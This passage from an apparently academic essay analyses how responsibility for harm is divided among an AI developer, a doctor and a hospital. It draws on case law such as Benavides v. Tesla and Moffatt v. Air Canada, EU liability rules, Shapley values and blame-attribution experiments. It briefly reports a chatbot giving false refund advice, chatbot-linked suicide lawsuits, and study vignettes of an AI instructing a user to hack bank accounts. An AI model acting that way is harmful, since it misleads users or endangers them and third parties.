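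A party's share of responsibility does not always determine how much it pays. Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full amount from any liable party, which can then seek contributions from the others. Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the responsibility for a $1 million harm to the doctor, 30% to the AI's developer and 20% to the hospital, but the developer is bankrupt. The patient loses $300,000 under several liability, but can recover it from the doctor or the hospital under joint and several liability. English law generally uses joint and several liability, while American states vary.

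### The Autopilot verdict

In a case over a car crash, a jury had to divide fault between a person and an automated system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent to look for his dropped phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend. Fortune (2025) reports that McGee settled a separate suit, so only Tesla was on trial.

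In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla owed only its own share of the $129 million in compensatory damages. Marquette University Law School puts that share at more than $42 million. Tesla also owed $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and do not depend on the percentages, so its total exceeded the entire compensatory award.

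Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) rejected Tesla's argument that McGee was the only cause. McGee accepted that he was responsible for driving safely and had failed to do so, but he had expected Autopilot to avoid a collision. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to rely on it too much. Judge Bloom noted that an injury can have several legal causes, and that a cause need not be the main one. She acknowledged that no design change could have ensured that McGee left his phone alone, but at that stage the plaintiffs did not have to rule out with certainty that he would have used it anyway.

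After the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator and had admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. It added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash at that speed. This is a serious objection to the claim that the car should have braked by itself, but a weaker one to the claim that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. According to evidence before Judge Bloom, Tesla could have done this, and federal accident investigators had recommended such limits. Tesla replied that more than 70 models had driver-assistance systems at the time and only one restricted where drivers could use them.

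Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla in the appeal, argued that a court should not punish a manufacturer when the jury found someone else mainly at fault. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argued that the verdict would deter companies from adding safety features, because a reckless user could always misuse them. The appeal was still pending in July. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, though its supporters can introduce it again.

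We should be careful about applying the 67% and 33% split to advice. Autopilot steers the car, whereas the AI in the discharge case can only make recommendations. Much of the case against Tesla also concerned where it let people use Autopilot and how it monitored them. In the discharge case, the hospital makes such decisions. A hospital that used its AI on patients unlike those in the developer's tests could face a similar argument.

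### Chatbots and the people who rely on them

Companies have also tried to deny responsibility for what their chatbots tell people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, a chatbot on the airline's website told him that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount later. Another page of the site correctly stated that customers could not do this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

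Moffatt v. Air Canada is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, but it deals directly with a person who relied on false advice from an AI. A customer has no general duty to check an airline's statements against each other, whereas a doctor has a duty to check whether a patient is fit to leave. A doctor therefore could not use Moffatt's argument without explaining why he relied on the AI.

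The question of free choice is most difficult in suits over suicides. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal chain. They made exceptions when, for example, the defendant had caused the person's disturbed state of mind or had a duty to protect them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether her son's act broke the chain. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California suit over the death of a 16-year-old, OpenAI argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death.

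In Hart and Honoré's terms, a distressed teenager's act is hardly free and informed. A user's knowledge can still matter to the law. In her order in the Tesla case, Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida cited *Garcia* for the rule that a plaintiff's knowledge of a product's risks may break the legal link between the product and the harm. Doctors' training teaches them more about such risks than most users know. But a doctor who knows that an AI sometimes makes mistakes may not know that it has made one about a particular patient.

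### The European rules

The European Union has made it easier to hold a manufacturer liable. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive also helps with the proof in several ways:

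- A court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court orders it to.
- A court presumes that a defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what the court is to presume is likely.

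The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. In the discharge case, it might show that this doctor would have sent the patient home whatever the AI recommended.

Unlike Florida law, the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when a third party, such as a careless doctor, also contributed to the damage. The manufacturer can only try to recover some of the money from the doctor afterward. Under a rule like this, Tesla could have owed the victims the full $129 million in compensation for a defective car, and McGee's 67% share would have affected only how Tesla and McGee divided that sum between them.

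A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a party's fault had led to an AI's harmful output. But its preamble excluded cases in which the AI only gave information or advice that a person took into account before acting. The Commission reasoned that the damage could be traced to the human act, so proving causation was no harder than without AI. In the discharge case, this holds for the doctor's part, but the AI's part is harder to prove because the hospital's records don't show what he would have done without the advice.

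### Judging errors by expected standards

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin turn the idea of expected conduct into a rule for classifying errors. They consider an AI that decides cases itself when it is confident and flags the rest for a human. An error is *inevitable* if a human working alone would also have made it, and *avoidable* if not. They tested the rule on diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays.

| Type of error | Who is responsible | Number of errors |
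|---|---|---|
| Inevitable and flagged | The human | 2 |
| Inevitable and not flagged | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |

The rule assigns 156 of the 158 errors, or about 99%, to the AI's side. However, the test used a neural network called ResNet-18 in place of a doctor and a weaker network in place of the AI. Which errors count as inevitable therefore depends on ResNet-18's mistakes. A real doctor would probably have made different mistakes, which would have moved errors between rows.

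The 83 errors in the middle row raise a more basic problem. ResNet-18 misdiagnosed those images too, so flagging them would not have changed the result. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin accept that the AI's failure to flag them had no causal effect, but they still hold the AI's side responsible because a responsible AI should always consider whether asking for help could prevent an error. This is reasonable as a standard of conduct, since a junior doctor who never asks for help is at fault even on days when the supervisor would have been wrong too. But more than half of the errors charged to the AI's side would have happened even with better flagging, and a court awarding damages would normally require that the failure to flag changed the outcome.

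They also measure the blame for introducing the AI at all, by comparing the combined system with a human working alone. On the X-rays, a standard accuracy score fell from 0.896 to 0.831. In a second test, GPT-4 replaced one of two people who graded school essays. The combined grades scored 0.478 for agreement with the correct grades, where 1 is perfect, so the blame was set at 0.522, the shortfall from 1. But the correct grades came from the human graders, so the human system was perfect by definition. Replacing one grader with another person would probably have produced some blame too.

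We can apply the sorting rule to the discharge case by treating every patient as flagged, since the doctor always makes the decision. If he would have discharged the patient without the AI's advice, the error was inevitable and he is responsible. If he discharged her only because the AI told him to, the error was avoidable and the AI's side is responsible. Given that the harm occurred, the probabilities of these two cases are 6/9 and 3/9, so the doctor is 67% responsible and the AI's side 33%. These percentages match the jury's figures in the Tesla case by coincidence.

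The rule was not designed for this situation. It attributes avoidable errors to the AI's side on the grounds that the AI should have asked a human to look. Here a human did look, and the advice misled him. The rule also doesn't divide the 33% between the AI and whoever designed the arrangement, or account for the check that the hospital skipped.

### Roles in the discharge case

We can't tell from the probabilities in the discharge case whether anyone failed in a duty, because that depends on what each party was supposed to do. Suppose the hospital bought the AI to judge whether patients were medically fit to leave, and expected doctors to read the file before deciding. The table adds different facts to the same case.

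| Added facts | Developer | Doctor | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hid a high error rate for patients like this one | Failed in its duty | Did his job | Did its job |
| The file contained clear signs of illness, which the doctor missed | Did its job | Failed in his duty | Did its job |
| The hospital's own rules required the second check | Did its job | Did his job | Failed in its duty |
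| All of the above | Failed in its duty | Failed in his duty | Failed in its duty |
| None of the above | Did its job | Did his job | Did its job |

If the doctors' response rates and the effect of the check are the same in every row, the unweighted Shapley value gives the AI 32%, the hospital 19% and the doctor 49% each time. When responsibility is divided by role, the doctor bears none in the first row, although he made the final decision. This seems right if he read the file carefully and had good reason to trust the AI. A jury would need to assign percentages only in the fourth row.

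In the last row, the patient is harmed but nobody has failed in a duty, so a purely role-based account leaves a responsibility gap. Product liability can close part of this gap, because a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. But being wrong about one patient does not necessarily make an AI defective if it performs as well as the public is entitled to expect.

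Legal standards of proof can also make liability depend on a small difference in probability. Under the rule Judge Bloom applied, a plaintiff loses if the evidence for and against causation is evenly balanced. The check had exactly a 50% chance of catching the mistake, so the hospital would owe nothing for skipping it, even if the hospital's own rules required the check. If the chance had been 51%, the hospital could have been liable.

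A more general objection is that the parties partly define their own roles. The hospital can adopt a policy that the doctor remains fully responsible for every discharge, and the developer can put the same statement in its contract. If the hospital then gives the doctor two minutes per patient, he has a duty he cannot perform. Braham and van Hees would not hold him responsible unless he had a reasonable opportunity to avoid the harm. A court that judged his duty by what he could reasonably have done in two minutes would look instead at the hospital, which set the schedule.

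## Whether the human's final choice reduces the advisor's responsibility

A hospital policy that makes the doctor fully responsible for every discharge rests on the assumption that his decision removes responsibility from the AI's side. Halpern, Beckers and others who define responsibility by what the harm depended on would reject that assumption, because in their view a later choice does not stop an earlier event from being a cause. Under Hart and Honoré's principle, a free and informed choice can stop the earlier event from counting as a cause.

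### The case for each side

The best argument for the dependence accounts starts with the doctor who discharges the patient only if the AI tells him to. Without the advice, the patient would have stayed in hospital. The harm came about through the doctor's choice, but advice always works through somebody's choice, so this cannot show that the advice played no part. If a person's approval were enough to clear the advisor, a developer could escape responsibility for any system by having someone approve its output, however little time that person had to review it.

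The best argument for the role account comes from the doctor who knows from a blood test that the patient is ill but uses the AI's recommendation as an excuse to discharge her and free a bed. If the doctor would not discharge her without that excuse, the advice is a but-for cause of the harm. Yet the advisor seems less responsible for the harm than it would be if the doctor had believed the advice. Adding a variable for what the doctor knew would not change the but-for result, because the harm would still depend on the advice.

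The two sides can reverse their positions when a doctor would have discharged the patient even without the advice, as is true of two-thirds of the doctors who follow it in the discharge case. The advice then fails the but-for test, but the advisor can still be responsible under Hart and Honoré's account if the advice was one of the doctor's reasons.

Both sides hold the advisor at least partly responsible when a doctor believes false advice and acts on it, so they disagree mainly about cases where the doctor knew the advice was false.

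### Pivotality and criticality

Psychologists have studied how people without legal or philosophical training divide responsibility. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, built a model of these judgments on Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. It combines two things:

- *Pivotality*: how close a person came to making the difference, which the degree of responsibility already measures.
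- *Criticality*: how important the person seemed for the outcome before anybody acted.

Pivotality depends on how a group's efforts combine. If a quiz team of four loses a point that any member could have won with the right answer, each member has a pivotality of 1. If all four acrobats in a human pyramid slip, each has a pivotality of 1/4, because the pyramid stands only if all of them hold their positions.

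When a doctor discharges a patient only because the AI recommends it, the advice and the decision are both pivotal, so pivotality gives no reason to treat them differently. Criticality, which is how much each matters to the patient's safety before anyone acts, does give a reason. An ill patient can stay in hospital only if the doctor admits her, but she can stay even if the AI gives wrong advice, since one doctor in ten would admit her anyway. The doctor is therefore slightly more critical than the AI. If every doctor followed the AI, this difference would disappear.

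Lagnado and colleagues also conclude from the experiments that people will hold several people fully responsible for the same outcome, rather than dividing a fixed amount of responsibility among them. However, they studied teams whose members had the same knowledge and intentions. Nobody in such a team misleads anyone else, so we need other evidence about advice.

### Following advice and ignoring it

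*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested whether advice excuses the person who follows it. Participants could keep 100 points, which were worth money, or keep 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Some first read advice, written by GPT-4 or a person, to make either the selfish or the generous choice. Another 633 Americans then judged the choices. They divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (the decider was fully responsible) to 100 (the advisor was fully responsible).

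When deciders followed selfish advice, the advisor's average share of responsibility was 38 points for a human and 36 for an AI. When deciders ignored generous advice and chose selfishly, it was about 16 for both. An advisor isn't responsible for a selfish choice it advised against, so some participants were probably avoiding the end of the scale. The difference of about 20 points shows how much responsibility participants assign to an advisor for advice that is followed better than the raw shares do.

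These deciders knew exactly what each option would do. If people thought that a free and informed choice completely cleared the advisor, the advisor's share of responsibility should have been about the same whether or not the decider followed its advice. Hart and Honoré could reply that the advisor was responsible for inducing the choice, but then a developer could not use the doctor's final decision as a complete defense.

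Participants could also spend up to 20 of their own points to reduce a decider's payment, but they could not punish the advisor. On average, they spent 5.4 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice, 4.3 when the decider had followed selfish advice and 6.1 when the decider had ignored generous advice. Whether the advice came from a person or an AI made no difference. Leib and colleagues describe their results on responsibility as exploratory.

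In an earlier study, *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) gave 746 people stories about a driver whose AI assistant was either active or inactive. The assistant communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated each party's responsibility from −100 to 100. After a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. The driver's rating was still 68 points above the active assistant's. Participants divided responsibility this way even though they strongly agreed that the assistant was a tool. In a follow-up study of 194 people, an assistant without AI did not significantly change either rating. However, the AI and non-AI assistants were tested in separate studies, so the comparison between them is less reliable than the comparison between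 active and inactive assistants.

The human's choice does not always reduce the AI's responsibility, even when the choice is a bad one. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024), in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, showed 50 people simulated car journeys that ended too late. A human and an AI each knew about different obstacles, and partway through, the human decided who would drive the rest of the way. Participants held the human more responsible if that decision was wrong given what the human knew, but the AI's average responsibility rating was the same either way.

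Participants also seemed to judge the human and the AI by different standards. Average ratings of the human had a correlation of 0.83 with the predictions of a model based on what the human should have expected and what would have happened after a different decision. Ratings of the AI had a correlation of 0.96 with how long it had driven. If people judge an AI mainly by what it physically does, they may underrate the responsibility of one that only gives advice. This conclusion is tentative because the AI in the study did drive, and its ratings varied little between journeys.

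### Humans who work with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Each participant read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications. One member was human, and the other was either an AI or a second human. Participants were not told which member had made the mistake. They divided responsibility between the two on sliders from 0 to 100. In some versions, they imagined being the human member.

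| Experiment and mistake | Human member | Human's share with an AI teammate | Human's share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discriminatory lending | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2. Falsified financial information | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2. Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3. Loans that clients couldn't repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4. Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
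| 4. Discriminatory lending | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human's share of responsibility was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI teammate, but participants in the first experiment still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people hold the human more responsible because they think an AI has less freedom to choose what it does. In the second experiment, participants' views of each teammate's autonomy accounted for less than half of the rise in the human's share, about 5 of 12 points. The researchers measured these views but did not vary the AI's autonomy, so participants who blamed the human may have rated him as more autonomous to justify it. Neither a threat to people's self-worth nor their beliefs about the AI's mind explained the effect. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and their AI was a teammate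 rather than an advisor.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied the AI's autonomy in stories where a user and an AI play different parts in hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much each party caused the losses, using a separate scale from 0 to 100 for each, so a high rating for one did not require a low rating for the other.

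| Who instructs whom | Instruction | Instructor's causal rating | Rating of whoever hacks the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User instructs AI | Make money by hacking bank accounts | 82 | 62 |
| User instructs AI | Make money | 51 | 80 |
| AI instructs user | Make money by hacking bank accounts | 56 | 84 |
| AI instructs user | Make money | 27 | 93 |

The case in the third row is the most similar to harmful advice. The AI was rated 56, well above zero, even though a human freely carried out its instruction. A human who gave the same instruction to an AI was rated 26 points higher.

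The instructor's rating fell by about 30 points when the party that received the instruction chose hacking for itself, and the fall was nearly the same whether that party was an AI or a human. People therefore seem to reduce an instructor's causal role when someone else, whether a human or an AI, chooses the harmful means. One weakness of this comparison is that an instruction just to make money is harmless, so the instructor's rating may have fallen because the instructor did nothing wrong. Another is that the human hackers knew what they were doing, unlike a doctor who believes false advice.

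The AI's causal responsibility rating rose from 62 to 80 when the AI chose the means, but was 78 when it chose the goal as well. If people simply assigned more causal responsibility to more autonomous systems, the rating should have risen again.

Carro and Lagnado then added a developer who had either ignored security tests showing that the AI could attack banks or failed to run the tests. Participants rated the developer as highly causal in both versions. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. In another study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this description lowered the user's causal rating from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. Chockler and Halpern's scores change similarly when a modeler splits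 the AI's output into two variables.

### Mock jurors judging doctors

Jurors are harder on a doctor who misses something that an AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. According to Bettelheim, when the AI had detected the problem, 72.9% sided with the patient over the brain bleed and 78.7% over the cancer. Fewer did so when the AI had also missed it. Jurors were also less likely to rule against the radiologist if they knew the AI's error rate.

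The version in which the AI and the radiologist both missed the problem is the closest to the discharge case. In that version, the AI's mistake helped the radiologist's defense, even though he made the final decision.

How the doctor reaches a decision matters too. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a similar case. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, one group heard that the radiologist looked at the scan after the AI had flagged it as abnormal, and decided that it was normal. Nearly 75% of this group found that he had failed in his duty of care, compared with 53% of the other group, which heard that he had read the scan twice. He made the same final decision and the same mistake in both versions, so participants were not judging him only on having made the final decision.

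In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the AI's advice from the effect of the treatment. In their story, a cancer patient comes to harm after her doctor gives her either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. The AI had recommended either the same dose or the other one. Each participant was randomly assigned one of the four versions and rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. The analysis covered 1,202 members of the American public, 248 German physicians and 1,358 members of the German public.

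| Dose given | AI's recommendation | American public | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Among Americans, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. The effect was less consistent in Germany, where it was statistically significant only for the nonstandard dose among physicians and only for the standard dose among the public.

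Such studies show when AI advice protects a doctor, but not who, if anyone, is held responsible instead. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the treatment had caused the harm and asked only about the doctor. A juror who excuses the doctor might blame the developer, the hospital or nobody.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the technology and the company behind it. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who warned that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people believe the operator controls the technology. They noted that people consistently considered physicians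 more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

The lending experiments support part of this claim, because the human received more responsibility with an AI teammate even when nothing showed who had made the mistake. But the advice experiments and the mock trials suggest that a doctor is less exposed to blame when he agrees with the AI than when he overrules it. A doctor worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to follow the AI even when he has doubts. None of these experiments varied how much control the human really had, so they did not test the central part of Elish's idea. An experiment could do this by telling some jurors that the doctor had two minutes to review the patient's file and others that he had twenty.

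### Where the findings conflict

In the driving study by Longin and colleagues, an active AI lowered the human's responsibility compared with an inactive one. In the lending experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, the human's responsibility was higher when an AI was involved than when another person was. Both results can be true if an AI takes some responsibility from a human, but less than another human would.

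The experiment on selfish choices fits this explanation, but its participants assigned a human advisor only about 2 points more responsibility than an AI advisor. The difference may have been small because they knew who had advised and who had decided. People who read the lending stories had to guess who was at fault, which left more room for their assumptions about AI. If so, the smaller difference is a better guide to medical advice, where the hospital's records show who did what.

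The findings on whether one party's responsibility reduces another's are harder to reconcile. In the car journeys, a bad decision by the human did not change the AI's rating, but in the hacking stories an instructor's rating fell when someone else chose the harmful means. Both studies rated each party on a separate scale, so the difference cannot arise from making participants divide a fixed amount of responsibility. People may assign less responsibility to an earlier party only when a later one introduces a new wrong, not when it merely makes a poor choice. If so, a doctor's carelessness would not reduce the AI's responsibility, but knowingly sending an ill patient home would. This explanation resembles Hart and Honoré's principle, but no one has tested it with advice.

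### What people's judgments can settle

Lay judgments have some authority on what counts as a cause. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, and American juries apply it directly. Philosophers also test definitions of cause against examples on which most people agree. If a definition implied that advice can never be a cause once a human has made the final choice, these experiments would be evidence that the definition does not match the ordinary concept of cause.

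These experiments can't show that people divide responsibility correctly. Describing the same AI as two components halved the user's causal rating, but it is hard to argue that the description changed what the user had caused. In the lending experiments, participants took on extra responsibility for mistakes they had no particular reason to think were theirs. The idea of a moral crumple zone also assumes that people can assign someone too much responsibility, which would be impossible if responsibility were whatever most people said it was. The experiments are better evidence of how a jury is likely to react and which rules the public would accept.

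### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies told participants what the doctor would have done without the advice, which is the fact that matters most under the dependence accounts. An experiment based on the discharge case could vary this along with two other facts:

- Without the advice, the doctor would have either kept the patient in hospital or discharged her anyway.
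- He either believed the advice or knew that the patient was ill.
- The advisor was an AI, a colleague giving her own opinion or a clerk who had to read out the result of a fixed formula.

This gives twelve versions of the story. Participants would rate the advisor, the doctor and the hospital on separate scales.

| Explanation of people's judgments | What should lower the advisor's rating |
|---|---|
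| They consider whether the advice made a difference | The doctor would have discharged the patient anyway |
| They trace responsibility back only to a free and informed choice | The doctor knew that the patient was ill |
| They hold advisors without autonomy less responsible | The advisor was the AI or the clerk |
| They hold AI less responsible simply because it is AI | The advisor was the AI, but not the clerk |

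In the most revealing version, the doctor would know that the patient was ill but would have kept her in hospital if the AI had not made its recommendation. The AI's rating should stay high if people judge by dependence and fall sharply if they judge by free choice. To test criticality as well, the researchers could tell some participants that doctors at this hospital almost always follow the AI's advice, and others that they rarely do.

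The experiment would have to be large to detect a small difference between human and AI advisors. If ratings varied as much as they did in the study of selfish choices, and each person read only one version, detecting a 10-point difference would require about 100 people for each type of advisor, and detecting a 2-point difference would require about 2,500 for each.

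## Whether the shares must add up, and who holds the organization's and the AI's

When an experiment rates each party on a separate scale, every party can score 100, whereas a jury's percentages must total 100. The right approach depends on whether responsibility for a harm is a fixed amount, so that holding one party more responsible means holding another less responsible. It also matters who counts as a party, since a hospital consists of many people and an AI may be unable to answer for anything.

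### The pie fallacy

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that when several people are responsible for the same harm, none of them is less responsible just because the others are responsible too. Philosophers who agree call the opposite assumption the *pie fallacy*, because it treats responsibility as a fixed amount that must be divided like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it.

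Suppose two assassins fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed the victim. Neither assassin weakens the link between the other's bullet and the death, so each is as responsible as a lone killer. Now suppose it takes both bullets to kill the victim. Zimmerman thought each assassin was still as responsible as a lone killer. Someone who rejects the pie fallacy can still disagree with him here, because neither bullet was enough on its own and each only partly caused the death. This reason doesn't depend on the other assassin's guilt, since each bullet would have been just as partial a cause if the second gun had gone off by accident.

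Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility ranks these cases in the opposite order. Each assassin scores 1 if both bullets were needed and 1/2 if either alone was enough, whereas Zimmerman would not reduce an assassin's responsibility in either case. His answer seems better as a judgment of conduct, since a second faulty AI should not make the first one's mistake less serious.

An advisor's responsibility can still fall when its advice works through someone else. Suppose a bomber lights a fuse, the fuse goes out, and a passer-by who also hates the victim relights it. The bomber seems less responsible than if the fuse had kept burning, but his responsibility would seem to fall just as much if lightning had relit it. On this account, his responsibility depends on whether the harm needed something abnormal to happen after his act. For advice, this gives much the same result as Hart and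 Honoré's principle, because trusting a reliable AI is a normal response and knowingly discharging an ill patient is not.

The philosopher D. E. Cooper raised a different objection in 1968. He compared a group's responsibility to the flavor of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. Friedenberg and Halpern note that he would probably reject efficiency, the requirement that the shares add up. In *Collective Responsibility*, Cooper observes that a tennis club remains the same club as members come and go, so a statement about the club doesn't mean the same as statements about its members. Critics reply that this may be true of a club's actions but doesn't show that the club has any *moral* responsibility.

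The stew comparison is somewhat persuasive in the discharge case. When the advice, the missing check and the doctor's decision were all but-for causes, the Shapley value gives each party a third only because nothing in the model distinguishes them. The equal split is a convention, and a court could choose a different split without getting any fact wrong.

### Why damages need a total

A patient who has lost $1 million should receive $1 million. But she would receive about $2.28 million if the AI's side, the hospital and the doctor each paid a fraction of her loss equal to the probability that their conduct was a but-for cause (7/9, 1/2 and 1, respectively).

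People who reject the pie fallacy can accept this, because being responsible for a harm is different from owing money for it. How much one party should pay can depend on who else is available to pay, even if its responsibility doesn't. In criminal law, two murderers can each serve a full sentence for one death, but they should not each pay the victim's family the full value of the same loss. Similarly, under joint and several liability, the victim collects only once.

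Fairness is another reason to want a fixed total. Braham and van Hees point out that people will see a distorted allocation of responsibility as unfair, and that it can send the wrong signal about how to behave. This is a good argument for accuracy, but accuracy doesn't always require a fixed total. Shares that add up to 100% can still put too much on the doctor, and telling two parties that each is fully responsible isn't a distortion if both are. The worry is more serious when penalties depend on the scores. If a regulator fined the doctor, the vendor and the hospital as though each alone had caused the whole harm, they might all become too cautious about difficult patients. A hospital could therefore judge each party's conduct on a separate scale and use a fixed total only for dividing money.

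### Whether causation comes in degrees

American juries consider the strength of the causal connection when they assign percentages. This assumes that one cause can be more of a cause than another, which philosophers dispute.

Zimmerman denied that causation comes in degrees. A bullet kills only if many other conditions hold, such as the absence of a wall or a bulletproof vest, and he saw a second assassin's bullet as just one more of these conditions. Defenders of degrees treat the missing wall as background and the second bullet as a cause. On their view, several events together cause an outcome if they are jointly sufficient for it and none is superfluous. Joint sufficiency does not come in degrees, but some events may contribute more to it than others, as co-authors can contribute unequally to a book. Probabilities can then measure each event's contribution.

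A more skeptical view is that no leading theory of causation captures the differences in contribution that seem to matter morally. On this view, the causal ideas we use in assigning blame are partly indeterminate, as shown by comparing two assassins whose bullets were each enough to kill with two whose bullets were both needed. Carolina Sartorio argues that causation has no degrees. She suggests that when many people contribute, their responsibility may merely seem diluted because of a psychological effect. Victor Tadros is mostly doubtful that people who contribute more to a threat are liable to suffer more harm to stop it, because the facts that would make one contribution larger than another seem to have little moral importance.

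The Shapley percentages in the discharge case don't depend on this dispute. They come from the probabilities that various acts were but-for causes and a rule for dividing the harm when several were, and neither requires one cause to be stronger than another. A jury's percentages are more open to challenge because, if Sartorio is right, jurors who think they are comparing causal strength must be comparing something else, such as fault.

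### Many hands and no hands

The hospital's share raises the question of who within the hospital is responsible, because many people usually have a part in a decision such as skipping the second check. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands*, writing that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for them. Van de Poel and colleagues later studied groups that are clearly responsible for an outcome, and tried to formalize how responsibility passes to their members. Friedenberg and Halpern point out that the logic in that work cannot directly express probabilities or what would have happened otherwise, so it could not produce figures like those in the discharge case.

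Philip Pettit described a *problem of no hands*, in which a group is responsible but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees think that Thompson and Pettit both reached their conclusions too quickly, but they accept that a *responsibility void*, an outcome for which no individual is responsible, can arise. For example, it can arise when people fail to coordinate, like the two friends who went to different meeting places. It can also arise when people hold mistaken but reasonable beliefs. Suppose the doctor is certain that the hospital's check catches every error, and the hospital is certain that its doctors never make one. Each then sees no chance of causing harm, so neither is responsible when harm occurs. In practice, nobody can reasonably put the chance of a mistake at exactly zero, and even a small chance is enough to prevent this kind of void.

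Pettit's own example concerns a group that votes on reasons instead of conclusions. List's *Group Responsibility* (2019) describes a version with three judges, which we can adapt to a hospital. Three reviewers may send a patient home only if her test results, her heart rate and her support at home are all satisfactory, and the group votes on each item separately. Each reviewer finds just one item unsatisfactory, a different one in each case. Every item therefore passes two votes to one, and the patient goes home although all three reviewers would have kept her in.

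Pettit concludes that no member is responsible for such a result. Braham and van Hees disagree, because a member could have prevented it by voting strategically, against his honest opinion. It may be reasonable to expect that on some committees, but a hospital can hardly expect a reviewer to misreport a heart rate. So the responsibility void is harder to dismiss here, unless we blame whoever decided that the reviewers should vote item by item.

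Braham and van Hees also prove that when a decision has at least three possible outcomes, a procedure can rule out both voids and *fragmentation* only if one person can dictate the result. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. In their example, a hiring committee's votes are tied between Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chair chooses Ben. Alice and Ben work in the same field, and Ben and Charlie are both men. The member who voted for Alice is therefore responsible for the committee hiring someone in that field, but not for it hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for it hiring a man, but not for it hiring someone in that field.

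Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation, where different parties are responsible for different aspects of a harm, than voids, where no one is responsible. But fragmentation makes any single set of percentages harder to defend, because the parties' shares are not shares of the same thing. For example, the vendor might answer for misleading the doctor, the hospital for leaving the patient without a backup, and the doctor for sending the patient home.

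### Procedures that leave a gap

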